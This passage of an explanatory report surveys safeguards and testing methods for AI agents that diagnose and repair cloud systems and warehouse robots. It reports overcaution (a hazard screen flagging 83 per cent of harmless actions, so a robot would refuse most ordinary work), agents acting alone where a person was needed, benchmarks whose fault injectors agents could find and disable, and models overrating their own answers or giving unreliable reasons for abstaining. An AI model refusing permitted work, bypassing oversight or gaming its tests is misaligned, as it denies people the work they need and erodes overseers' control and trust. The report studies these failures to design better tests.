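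A pass means that the repair is correct in the model, which guarantees the result only if the model matches the physical world. The model divides the workspace into regions, and in it each skill always ends where its description says. A program could therefore prove that the warehouse robot's route never leaves its lane, even though the worn tyre would pull the robot 30 centimetres to the left. The method can respond to a failed assumption, as with the cup, only if somebody wrote the assumption down and the sensors detect the failure.

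### Testing a recovery plan on a learned model

Few cloud systems come with a full set of written rules to verify against. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing*, instead trained a small neural network on past faults to predict the effect of each repair step. A language model builds a plan from steps such as restarting a service, adding capacity or redirecting traffic. The network simulates the plan, and the system scores it:

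score = −(a × predicted risk + b × predicted severity of what remains of the fault)

Here a and b are weights. The system carries out the plan only if the score exceeds a threshold.

On faults injected into OpenStack, a software platform for running clouds, the system restored service in 72 seconds on average, 15 per cent less than the 85 seconds the best earlier method took. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 40 per cent, but no comparison in its results table supports that figure. When the researchers skipped the check and carried out plans directly, recovery took 76.5 seconds, a difference well within the variation between runs. Skipping the check also lowered a "safety score" from 0.89 to 0.58, but the paper doesn't define the score, so it's unclear how much harm the check prevented.

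The most relevant result for a changing environment involves a new kind of fault, a combined processor and memory deadlock, for which only 40 per cent of recoveries succeeded at first. The rate rose above 80 per cent after about 15 rounds of practice, as the system learned to adjust the language model's instructions. On a live service, the early failures would have prolonged real outages. A network trained on past faults has little basis for predicting how a restart will affect a new fault, or a service that engineers have since rebuilt. RoboDx's simulator tool worked so well only because its predictions were exact.

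### Screening each action for hazards

A hazard screen checks one action at a time. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models to judge from an image whether a proposed action is dangerous in that scene. Watering a plant is dangerous if there is a power strip under the plant, but moving the power strip away is safe, so the screen can't just look for dangerous objects. Each check takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds.

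The team tested the screens on 329 real photographs, with dangerous and harmless cases in roughly equal numbers. The larger EMBGuard model was right 54 per cent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 58 per cent of the time, while people scored 86 per cent on a sample. Gemini's main problem was false alarms. It classified 83 per cent of the harmless cases as dangerous, so a robot that acted on its classifications would refuse most of its ordinary work.

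In a second test, the models screened plans step by step in the household simulator that IS-Bench uses. Gemini missed 12 per cent of the dangerous steps, Qwen3-VL-32B 29 per cent and GPT-5.1 36 per cent. Gemini missed the fewest partly because it raised so many alarms, about three-quarters of which were false.

A warning is also much less useful if it names the wrong danger, because it can misdirect a precaution just as a wrong diagnosis can misdirect a repair. The researchers gave the screens' warnings to other models, which had to choose a precaution. These models chose a suitable one 90 per cent of the time when the warning had both the type of risk and its source right, 59 per cent when only the source was wrong, and 28 per cent when both were wrong. For example, if a pan's handle sticks out over the edge of a stove, a warning about fire may lead the robot to guard against fire and leave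 the handle where someone can knock it.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the screen can't detect a hazard outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove. So in a warehouse, a new stack of boxes in front of the camera could weaken this safeguard without triggering an error message.

### Debate among several models

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by having several models debate. In their system, MADRA, three models separately judge whether an instruction is safe. A fourth scores their arguments on logic, evidence, clarity and coverage of the risks, and the three then revise their answers. The debate ends when they agree or, if they still disagree after the last round, by majority vote.

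| Model | No safety prompt | Safety prompt, one model | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9 / 0.0 | 7.1 / 23.8 | 3.2 / 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.6 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 31.5 | 8.8 / 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 33.6 | 9.3 / 7.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 / 1.5 | 19.3 / 45.6 | 7.9 / 28.2 |

*Percentage of dangerous instructions accepted / safe instructions refused, calculated from Wang and colleagues.*

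Debate produced fewer false refusals than a safety prompt for all four models in the table, and fewer missed hazards for three of them. But even a modest rate of false refusals is a burden when real dangers are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 instructions to a warehouse robot are dangerous. At GPT-4o's rates, debate would stop nearly all of the 10, but it would also refuse about 150 of the 990 safe ones. Roughly 94 per cent of its refusals would be false alarms, and staff might start to override refusals without checking them.

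The debate takes 10 to 15 seconds, long enough for a person to walk at least 15 metres. It also relies on a text description of the scene, so adding debaters can't supply a fact that the description leaves out. If three models each missed a hazard 10 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if the description doesn't mention the worker in the aisle, all three will probably miss the worker, so their agreement is no evidence of safety.

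### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

A plan that passes every check may still do harm. The Stratus agent therefore reverses a group of repair actions if its severity score has risen. This rule, which Chen and colleagues call *transactional no-regression*, is meant to let the agent try out repairs safely. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, includes rollback among its recommended practices for agents.

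In SREGym, repeated attempts helped Stratus repair many of the systems it had first misdiagnosed, but those runs don't show how much of the benefit came from undoing the failed repairs.

The undo rule can give the wrong result when something else in the system changes. Suppose a correct repair would lower the severity score from 15 to 9, but an unrelated network failure meanwhile adds 8. The score ends at 17, so the agent reverses a good repair. A drop in traffic could likewise hide the damage from a bad repair. If the agent undoes a repair by restoring an old copy of a settings file, it may also erase a change that an engineer made in the meantime.

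Some actions can't be reversed. In a cloud system, these include deleting data that has no backup or sending a message to customers. They are much more common with robots. A robot that breaks bottles while moving a bin can return the bin to its shelf but can't mend the bottles. If an agent shortens the scanner's stopping distance and the robot hits a worker, restoring the setting won't undo the injury.

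Reversing a robot's movement needs its own safety check, because a robot that backs out of an aisle may hit someone who has stepped in behind it. The undo rule also relies on measuring harm after it has happened, which may be acceptable for a slow website but not for an injury. For robots, it is safer to try the repair first where failure would do little damage, such as in an empty, fenced area. Such a trial can miss faults that appear only in normal work, as when the warehouse robot stays in its lane when empty but drifts under a full load.

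### Matching the remedy to the failure

Agents can also get stuck repeating a remedy that doesn't work. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a program that supervises an agent's use of tools. The program classifies each failure and chooses a matching remedy. It waits and retries after a timeout, corrects a badly formed request, fetches outdated information again, or cross-checks sources that disagree. It then verifies the result. If it reaches its limit on attempts, time or cost, it stops, returns a partial answer or asks for help.

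The researchers tested the program on 100 invented tasks, with seven kinds of fault in the agent's tools. It completed 98.8 per cent of runs, compared with 94.5 per cent for plain retrying, 93.8 per cent for replanning from scratch and 70.1 per cent for a fixed sequence with no recovery. Its lead was largest when it had few chances to recover.

| Method | One recovery attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
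|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched remedy | 94.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Full replanning | 88.2 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| Plain retry | 85.3 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

*Percentage of runs completed, from a separate experiment by Suresh Babu and Agrawal.*

This suggests that matching the remedy to the failure would matter most for robots, where each failed attempt can cause damage. However, the same two researchers designed the faults and the remedies, so every fault in the test had a remedy ready. The main test also used no live language model. In a small trial with a live model, all three recovery methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the trial could not show which was best.

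An unfamiliar failure may have no matching remedy, or it may resemble a familiar one. In SREGym's retry storm, for example, an agent that retried after each timeout would add to the load. Capping the number of attempts would limit the harm.

The researchers also made some tools return plausible but wrong results with no error message. Verification reduced the share of answers that were wrong and undetected from 13 to 18 per cent to zero. But the verifier checked answers against each task's own success criteria, and a repair agent facing a new fault has no such criteria. For actions with irreversible effects, Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger verification and possibly confirmation by a person.

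### Keeping the language model away from the controls

Another approach is to limit what a wrong plan can do. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, tested this on a 1.83-metre underwater vehicle in a lake. An ordinary controller steers the vehicle, updating its commands 20 times a second. The language model proposes only the route, the speed and how tightly to turn. It does this at the start and again if monitoring software confirms a fault, for instance because the vehicle has strayed more than three metres from its route.

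A separate program checks each proposal against the edge of the lake, the speed limits and the tightest turn the vehicle can make. If a proposal fails, the program sends the model the limit that was broken, and the model generates a new proposal. After a set number of failures, the vehicle holds its heading and slows down.

For the main trial, the researchers removed the vehicle's lower rudder and gave it a route with turns of 4-metre radius, which were now too tight for it. When the vehicle strayed from the route, the model proposed widening the turns to a 12-metre radius and halving the speed. The proposal passed all the checks, and the vehicle completed its mission. The paper describes one lake run with this fault.

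The check worked because the researchers already knew how the fault would affect the vehicle. They estimated the tightest turn as

minimum radius = length ÷ (2 × sin δ)

where δ is the largest effective rudder angle. The healthy rudder turns up to 60 degrees, which gives 1.83 ÷ (2 × sin 60°), or about 1.06 metres. From turning trials before the experiment, the researchers estimated a minimum of about 10 metres without the lower rudder. If the program had still used the healthy figure, the 4-metre turns would have passed this check. A fault that nobody had measured, such as a bent rudder, could leave the program with a similarly wrong limit. The vehicle might then stray again and ask for another plan, which is tolerable in open water but not in an aisle with people in it.

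In the warehouse, the equivalent would be to let the agent propose routes and speeds while the robot's controller enforces a speed cap and the protective stop works independently. The agent must not be able to change the cap or the scanner's stopping distance. After a wrong diagnosis, the agent could still send the robot down the wrong aisle, but it could not switch off the protection against hitting someone.

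This separation doesn't keep the limits up to date. Someone has to measure the robot's braking distance again whenever its tyres, load or floor change. The fallback also has to suit the robot's surroundings. Holding a heading and slowing down makes sense in a lake, but a warehouse robot doing the same could roll into a shelf.

### Asking a person

An agent should hand over to a person when the remaining causes need different repairs and it has no safe way to tell them apart. It should also hand over when a repair can't be undone, when it would alter a safety function, or when the allowed attempts have run out. The agent's own judgement of when to hand over is unreliable, since one open model in EmbodiSafety usually tried to recover by itself in cases that needed a person. Ordinary software can instead require a person's approval for a fixed list of actions. That list needs updating when the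 system changes, because restarting a program may be harmless until the company connects it to a conveyor belt.

Human approval helps only if the reviewer notices when the diagnosis is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

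Experts may be less prone to automation bias on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias used experts this way. This is encouraging for engineers who review diagnoses of machines they know well. A deployment shift could remove some of that advantage, because the reviewer may be as new to the changed system as the agent is.

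Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites some earlier experiments in which it did and others in which people relied on automation less. The effect may depend on the task. Mental load also seems to matter. According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, as an engineer does during an outage. The same paper notes that the fluent explanations language models give with their advice make it seem more credible.

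None of these findings shows what share of wrong fault diagnoses an engineer would catch. The agent's mistake in blaming an outdated map for the warehouse robot's drift would be hard to catch, because the log contains the warnings exactly as the agent described them. The engineer would have to consider what else could cause the warnings, then compare the wheel counts with the ceiling camera's record.

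Since people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more effort, the approval screen should probably show that comparison next to the diagnosis instead of linking to the logs. In EnvOS, language models did much better when they saw the current value than when they got a reminder to look it up. Nobody seems to have tested such a screen with engineers who review repairs.

A reviewer who has only the agent's images and logs may miss the same facts as the agent. Someone standing beside the robot can inspect the tyre and see whether anyone is in the way. But conditions can change while the repair is being approved, so the software has to check them again when the repair begins.

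## What tests would show that an agent is reliable?

Safeguards limit the harm from a wrong repair, but a warehouse operator still has to decide which repairs to let an agent attempt. Suppose the agent investigates faulty robots, proposes repairs and carries them out once a person approves. The operator could first test it on many injected faults in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody, and then on fewer faults in real robots.

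### Choosing the test cases

A fault counts as known if its type appears in the agent's manuals or repair records, and as new if the testers have kept it out of both. A scene is stable if only the agent's own actions change it. Combining these two distinctions gives four groups of cases.

| | Stable scene | Changing scene |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | A worn tyre makes the robot drift | A mechanic changes the worn tyre while the agent reads the logs |
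| New fault | A new model of laser scanner loses accuracy as it warms up | The scanner warms up, and a worker parks a pallet on the test route |

The stable and changing versions of a case should start from the same fault and scene, so that testers can calculate the agent's conditional robustness. Testers have to confirm from a log that each change happened after the agent read the old value. Some robots should have no fault, to catch an agent that always reports a failure. Others should have two faults, one of them hard to notice.

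Clark and colleagues advise testers to inject defects rather than symptoms. If testers make a robot drift by adding a false steering command, the only repair that works is to switch off the test program. They could instead cause the drift by fitting a worn tyre, which is a real defect the agent can find.

The agent must not be able to find the answers in the test. Clark and colleagues report that in two older cloud benchmarks, the programs that injected the faults ran where an agent could find and disable them. Dan found that a simple program could name the right cause on 79 per cent of RoboDx's tasks just by reading the files that control how the benchmark generates faults. No agent that chose its own probes did as well. The warehouse testers should therefore keep such files private and hold back some kinds of fault for the final test.

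The program that checks repairs needs to be tested before any agent runs. In the first trial, Dan's checking program accepted the correct repair in all 592 checks and rejected all 1,480 wrong repairs. In a harder trial, Dan added wrong edits to correctly repaired code. The program accepted 132 of these edits. Nearly all were harmless, but two broke a stated requirement by leaving the robot turning on the spot at its goal. The program missed this because it checked only the robot's forward speed. In a warehouse, a robot that keeps turning at the packing station could hit someone.

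Wrong answer keys also distort test results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of 50 customer-service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, the agents' confidence matched their results better, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

### Why one average misleads

Each run should produce five separate scores.

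| Score | What the testers count |
|---|---|
| Detection | Failures the agent reports, and healthy robots it wrongly reports |
| Diagnosis | Cases where it names every injected fault and no others |
| Repair | Robots that pass hidden test drives after a restart, both empty and fully loaded |
| Leftover faults | Injected faults still present after a repair that passes |
| Dangerous actions | Actions that are hazardous when they take effect, even if nobody is in the way |

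A test should also report results separately for each of the four groups of cases. Suppose agent A diagnoses 95 per cent of familiar cases correctly and 40 per cent of new ones. If 5 per cent of cases are new, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 92 per cent. If half are new, its overall accuracy falls to about 68 per cent, even though its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged.

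An operator who compares only averages can also choose the wrong agent. Agent B is right on 90 per cent of familiar cases and 80 per cent of new ones. When 5 per cent of cases are new, B averages 89.5 per cent, which is lower than A's average. B is the better choice once new cases exceed about 11 per cent, as they might in the month after the warehouse replaces its scanners. An operator who knows both agents' scores on familiar and new cases can recalculate the averages for any mix.

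Dangerous actions should not go into an average, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still have an excellent mean score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

### How many harmless trials are enough?

If the agent takes a dangerous action with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

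(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent takes no dangerous action in n independent trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of dangerous actions is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 trials without a dangerous action support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. A claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such trials.

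Even one dangerous action greatly increases the number of runs needed to support a claim of reliability. *CORE-RL*, a 2026 paper on testing simulated robot controllers, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. By the same method, testers would need 77 runs if one failed and 105 if two did. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while success still looks possible. That saves time, but testers must fix the stopping rule in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result makes the upper limit on the failure rate too optimistic.

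A small risk of a dangerous action in each repair can be unacceptable over a year. If an agent makes 500 repairs and each has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous action, the chance of at least one is 99 per cent. If the risk per repair is 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

The bound covers only the conditions the testers sampled, so 300 repairs on a dry floor don't show how reliable the agent is on a wet one. The trials must also be independent. If the agent tends to treat each fault the same way every time, 300 runs on the same ten faults may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

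Repeated attempts can raise the risk further if progress carries over from one to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Testers start the agent at each step several times and check whether it ever completes that step. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support, with 97.5 per cent confidence, a risk of at most 1 per cent over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that limit over only 10 attempts.

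An accident during repairs could build up in a similar way. One failed repair might shorten the scanner's stopping distance, and a later one might raise the robot's speed. Restoring the original settings after every failed attempt would reduce this risk. The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also depends on an assumption the test can't confirm, that no step is easier in real use than in the test, whatever the agent has done before.

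### Succeeding every time

Testers can run each case several times to check whether the agent succeeds consistently, which a single run can't show. The metric pass^k is the share of cases in which all k runs succeed.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how often they succeed five times in a row on the same case. Suppose both succeed in 80 per cent of runs. The first always succeeds on 80 of 100 cases and always fails on the other 20, so it succeeds five times in a row on 80 per cent of cases. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success on each run of every case, so it succeeds five times in a row on only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). An operator could learn which repairs not to give the first agent. The second could fail at any repair, though a retry would often work if the failed attempt did no damage.

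Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks involved customer service and general assistance such as web research. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words where they could, but models still often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

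These models usually coped with broken tools, but many were sensitive to the wording of the request. The warehouse tests should therefore include several wordings of the same fault report, such as "robot 41 pulls left" and "robot 41 keeps leaving its lane". None of Rabanser and colleagues' tasks was a repair, so their results are a reason to repeat the runs but can't be used to estimate how well a repair agent would do.

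The programme has 100 different cases in each of the four groups and runs each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. If no run includes a dangerous action and the runs are independent, the formula gives a bound of 0.15 per cent. Treating the five runs of a case as a single trial reduces the count to 400 trials and gives a more cautious bound of 0.75 per cent.

### Marking a diagnosis

The testers know which fault they injected, but they still have to decide whether the agent's written answer names it. Comparing the answer's wording with a description of the fault is easy, but it can give credit to an answer that names the wrong cause. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports of real incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave language models a summary of each incident and asked for the root cause.

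In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because engineers had changed the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's diagnosis was a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database". It still scored highly because it shared terms such as "file upload" and "users" with the correct answer. Root causes are often written as "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B is the cause. The incident summary already describes A, so a model can gain points by repeating A without identifying B.

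Software that compares the meanings of texts can also give wrong diagnoses high scores. GPT-4.1 averaged 80 to 82 out of 100 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, but when Tran and colleagues read a sample of its answers, only 34 of 125 gave the right cause. Across three models, 26.4 per cent were right. The models had only a short summary and no tools, so these results aren't a fair estimate of how well an agent with access to the system would do.

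A language model can grade an agent's answers better if it follows a checklist. SREGym's checklist has three groups of yes-or-no questions, each group worth three points. They check whether the diagnosis names the right component, describes the fault correctly, and avoids overstating or understating what the fault affected. A diagnosis needs seven of the nine points to pass, so it fails if it gets a whole group wrong.

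Clark and colleagues measured agreement between markers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The marking model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert 95 per cent of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. With the same checklist, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.70 against the expert and Kimi K2.5 reached 0.76.

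GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.94. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. But both models may have made the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a check by people. Tran and colleagues chose not to use a model as a marker, partly because models tend to rate their own answers too highly. That concern applies to SREGym, where Sonnet also powered some of the agents it marked. For the warehouse, two robot engineers could independently mark a sample that includes plenty of new faults, without knowing which agent wrote each answer.

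Tests should also score the agent's evidence, as *Cloud-OpsBench* does. *Cloud-OpsBench* reviewed 100 investigations that reached the right answer but were marked as having incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In another 22, it guessed while other causes were still possible. In the remaining 5, it found valid evidence that was missing from the benchmark's list of required facts, so the marking was slightly too strict.

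Scoring evidence separately also shows what needs improvement. GPT-5 collected all the evidence but still gave the wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the online-shop cases. The much smaller Qwen3-14B did so in 21.7 per cent, so better searching alone would not have fixed those cases. In the warehouse, full marks for diagnosing the worn tyre might require the agent to confirm the drift, show that the wheel counts do not match the camera, and get a measurement of the tyre.

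### Live systems or recordings?

Researchers disagree about whether to test agents on live systems or recorded ones. Clark and colleagues argue for live systems because noise, missing information and constant change are part of the job. An agent on a live system can try something and see how the system responds, while a recording, they argue, reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs.

*Cloud-OpsBench* objects to live tests because the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, depending on traffic and which servers are busy. Two agents may therefore get different scores because the fault varied. Repeating the runs helps to average out these differences, but each run needs a clean system, a period of normal traffic, a confirmed fault and a reset afterwards. *Cloud-OpsBench* avoids these problems by recording each failure once and storing the answers to requests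 an agent might make. It stores an average of 599 answers per case for the online shop and 1,708 for the railway-ticket service.

Tests that use recordings miss some of the problems an agent would face in a changing environment. If the agent makes a request that the recording doesn't cover, it gets an error or an empty result, which it could mistake for a symptom. The agent also can't try a repair, and nothing it reads can become outdated. Recording may also favour faults with stable, clear symptoms. The developers dropped 46 of 800 planned cases because the faults didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, but real robots have intermittent faults.

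Recordings work well for comparing how two versions of an agent diagnose failures, because any difference in the evidence they collect comes from their own choices. Testing repairs, or how an agent handles a change mid-task, requires a system that responds to the agent's actions. For robots, a simulator has some of the advantages of both methods, because testers can restart it from exactly the same state and it reacts to what the agent does. The operator could check each new version of the agent on recordings of real failures and use the simulator for the four groups of cases.

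### Knowing when not to answer

An agent that recognises its own uncertainty can call a mechanic instead of guessing. Its stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure calibration, testers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*, which is 0 for perfect calibration.

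Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which answers to trust. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistance tasks, where some of the newest models had got worse.

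The operator needs a confidence cut-off below which the agent hands the case to a person. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to choose one. Experts mark the agent's answers from a pilot, and the method picks the cut-off that lets the most answers through while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit. The error rate stays below that limit with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, but only if later cases resemble those in the pilot.

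A model's confidence scores may not match its accuracy after a deployment shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration got worse on shifted data even where accuracy partly held up. A test of accuracy alone could therefore miss the problem.

An old cut-off can be too strict as well as too loose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a cut-off from one set of exam questions to another. For the Qwen and Gemma models, it was so strict that no answers passed. A repair agent with such a cut-off would be safe only because it never made a repair.

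*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a small program that judges whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. Its calibration error was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on a new benchmark. With the old cut-off, 14 per cent of its judgements on the new benchmark were right. A cut-off chosen for that benchmark raised this to 87 per cent. The two figures add up to about 100, as they would if the new cut-off had reversed nearly every judgement. The higher figure therefore isn't good evidence that the program could still tell the cases apart.

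General corrections to a model's confidence scores help only partly. The usual one, temperature scaling, adjusts all the scores by a single factor. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models remained overconfident on shifted data after this correction. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give better confidence estimates, which also improved their estimates on new kinds of question, but some miscalibration remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method that worked well on familiar data did worse than the model's raw probabilities when transferred to mathematics.

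These experiments all used questions about texts, exams or videos, not broken machines, but they are still a good reason for the operator to set the cut-off again after changing tyres, scanners or the agent's model. Setting it again requires new cases with known answers, which the testers can create by injecting faults into the changed system.

A test that gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer encourages guessing, because a guess can't lower the score. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) notes that existing tests of incident diagnosis score whether the agent finds the cause. Its own tests also allow the agent to conclude "cannot determine", and use real investigation reports to decide when that conclusion is right.

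A penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and handing the problem over scores 0. If the agent's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is better than handing over only if p is more than 0.8. The operator can set a larger penalty for repairs that would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong.

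*EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, in which even strong reasoning models frequently answered when they should have held back. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found the opposite mistake. Offering an "Unknown" option made models give up on questions they could often answer. Without that option, they got about 66 per cent of those questions right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models had said that almost all the questions they refused were ones nobody could answer, so an agent's explanation for handing over isn't reliable either.

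Each case could come in two versions, to test for both excessive caution and guessing. For example, a worn left tyre and a sensor that counts too many turns of the left wheel would both make the wheel counts overstate how far that wheel has travelled. In the first version, the agent can ask a mechanic to measure the tyre, so it should find the cause. In the second, nobody is available to measure it, so the agent should say that either part could be at fault. An agent that hands over both versions is too cautious, and one that names a single cause in both is guessing in the second.

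### From the simulator to the warehouse floor

Even a good simulator leaves out part of what happens to a real robot. Tyres lose grip on dust, loads shift, sensors get dirty and networks delay commands. People also behave in ways the simulator doesn't model. The operator therefore needs real trials, in stages that expose people to risk only after the agent has passed the safer tests.

In the first stage, the agent diagnoses real failures while mechanics work as usual without seeing its diagnoses. This tests the agent on real logs and naturally occurring faults. Because the mechanics may not always find the true cause, the testers should also fit worn tyres and tilt scanners themselves, so that they know the cause of some failures for certain.

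Next, the agent repairs robots in an empty, fenced area. The robots drive first without a load and then with a full one, and padded dummies on moving carts take the place of people. The testers run the same cases in the simulator and compare the results case by case. If the agent passes 90 per cent of the cases in both settings but fails different ones, the simulator doesn't predict its behaviour well, and thousands of simulated runs without a failure are weak evidence about the real robot.

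In the third stage, the agent works in the warehouse but makes only reversible repairs that a person has approved. It has no access to safety settings. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a closed pilot, and that they demand more of agents that act without review. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be a useful assistant to a mechanic but unfit to make repairs alone.

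Real trials can't feasibly show that the whole agent takes a dangerous action less than once in 10,000 repairs. If a trial takes 20 minutes, the 30,000 trials needed would take 10,000 hours, or over a year of testing day and night on one robot. By then, the operator would probably have replaced the model. A protective stop is much quicker to test separately. If a robot can approach a dummy, stop and reverse in 30 seconds, 30,000 trials take 250 hours. Those trials should include worn tyres, full loads and dusty floors, because the stop has to work even when the agent has missed a fault.
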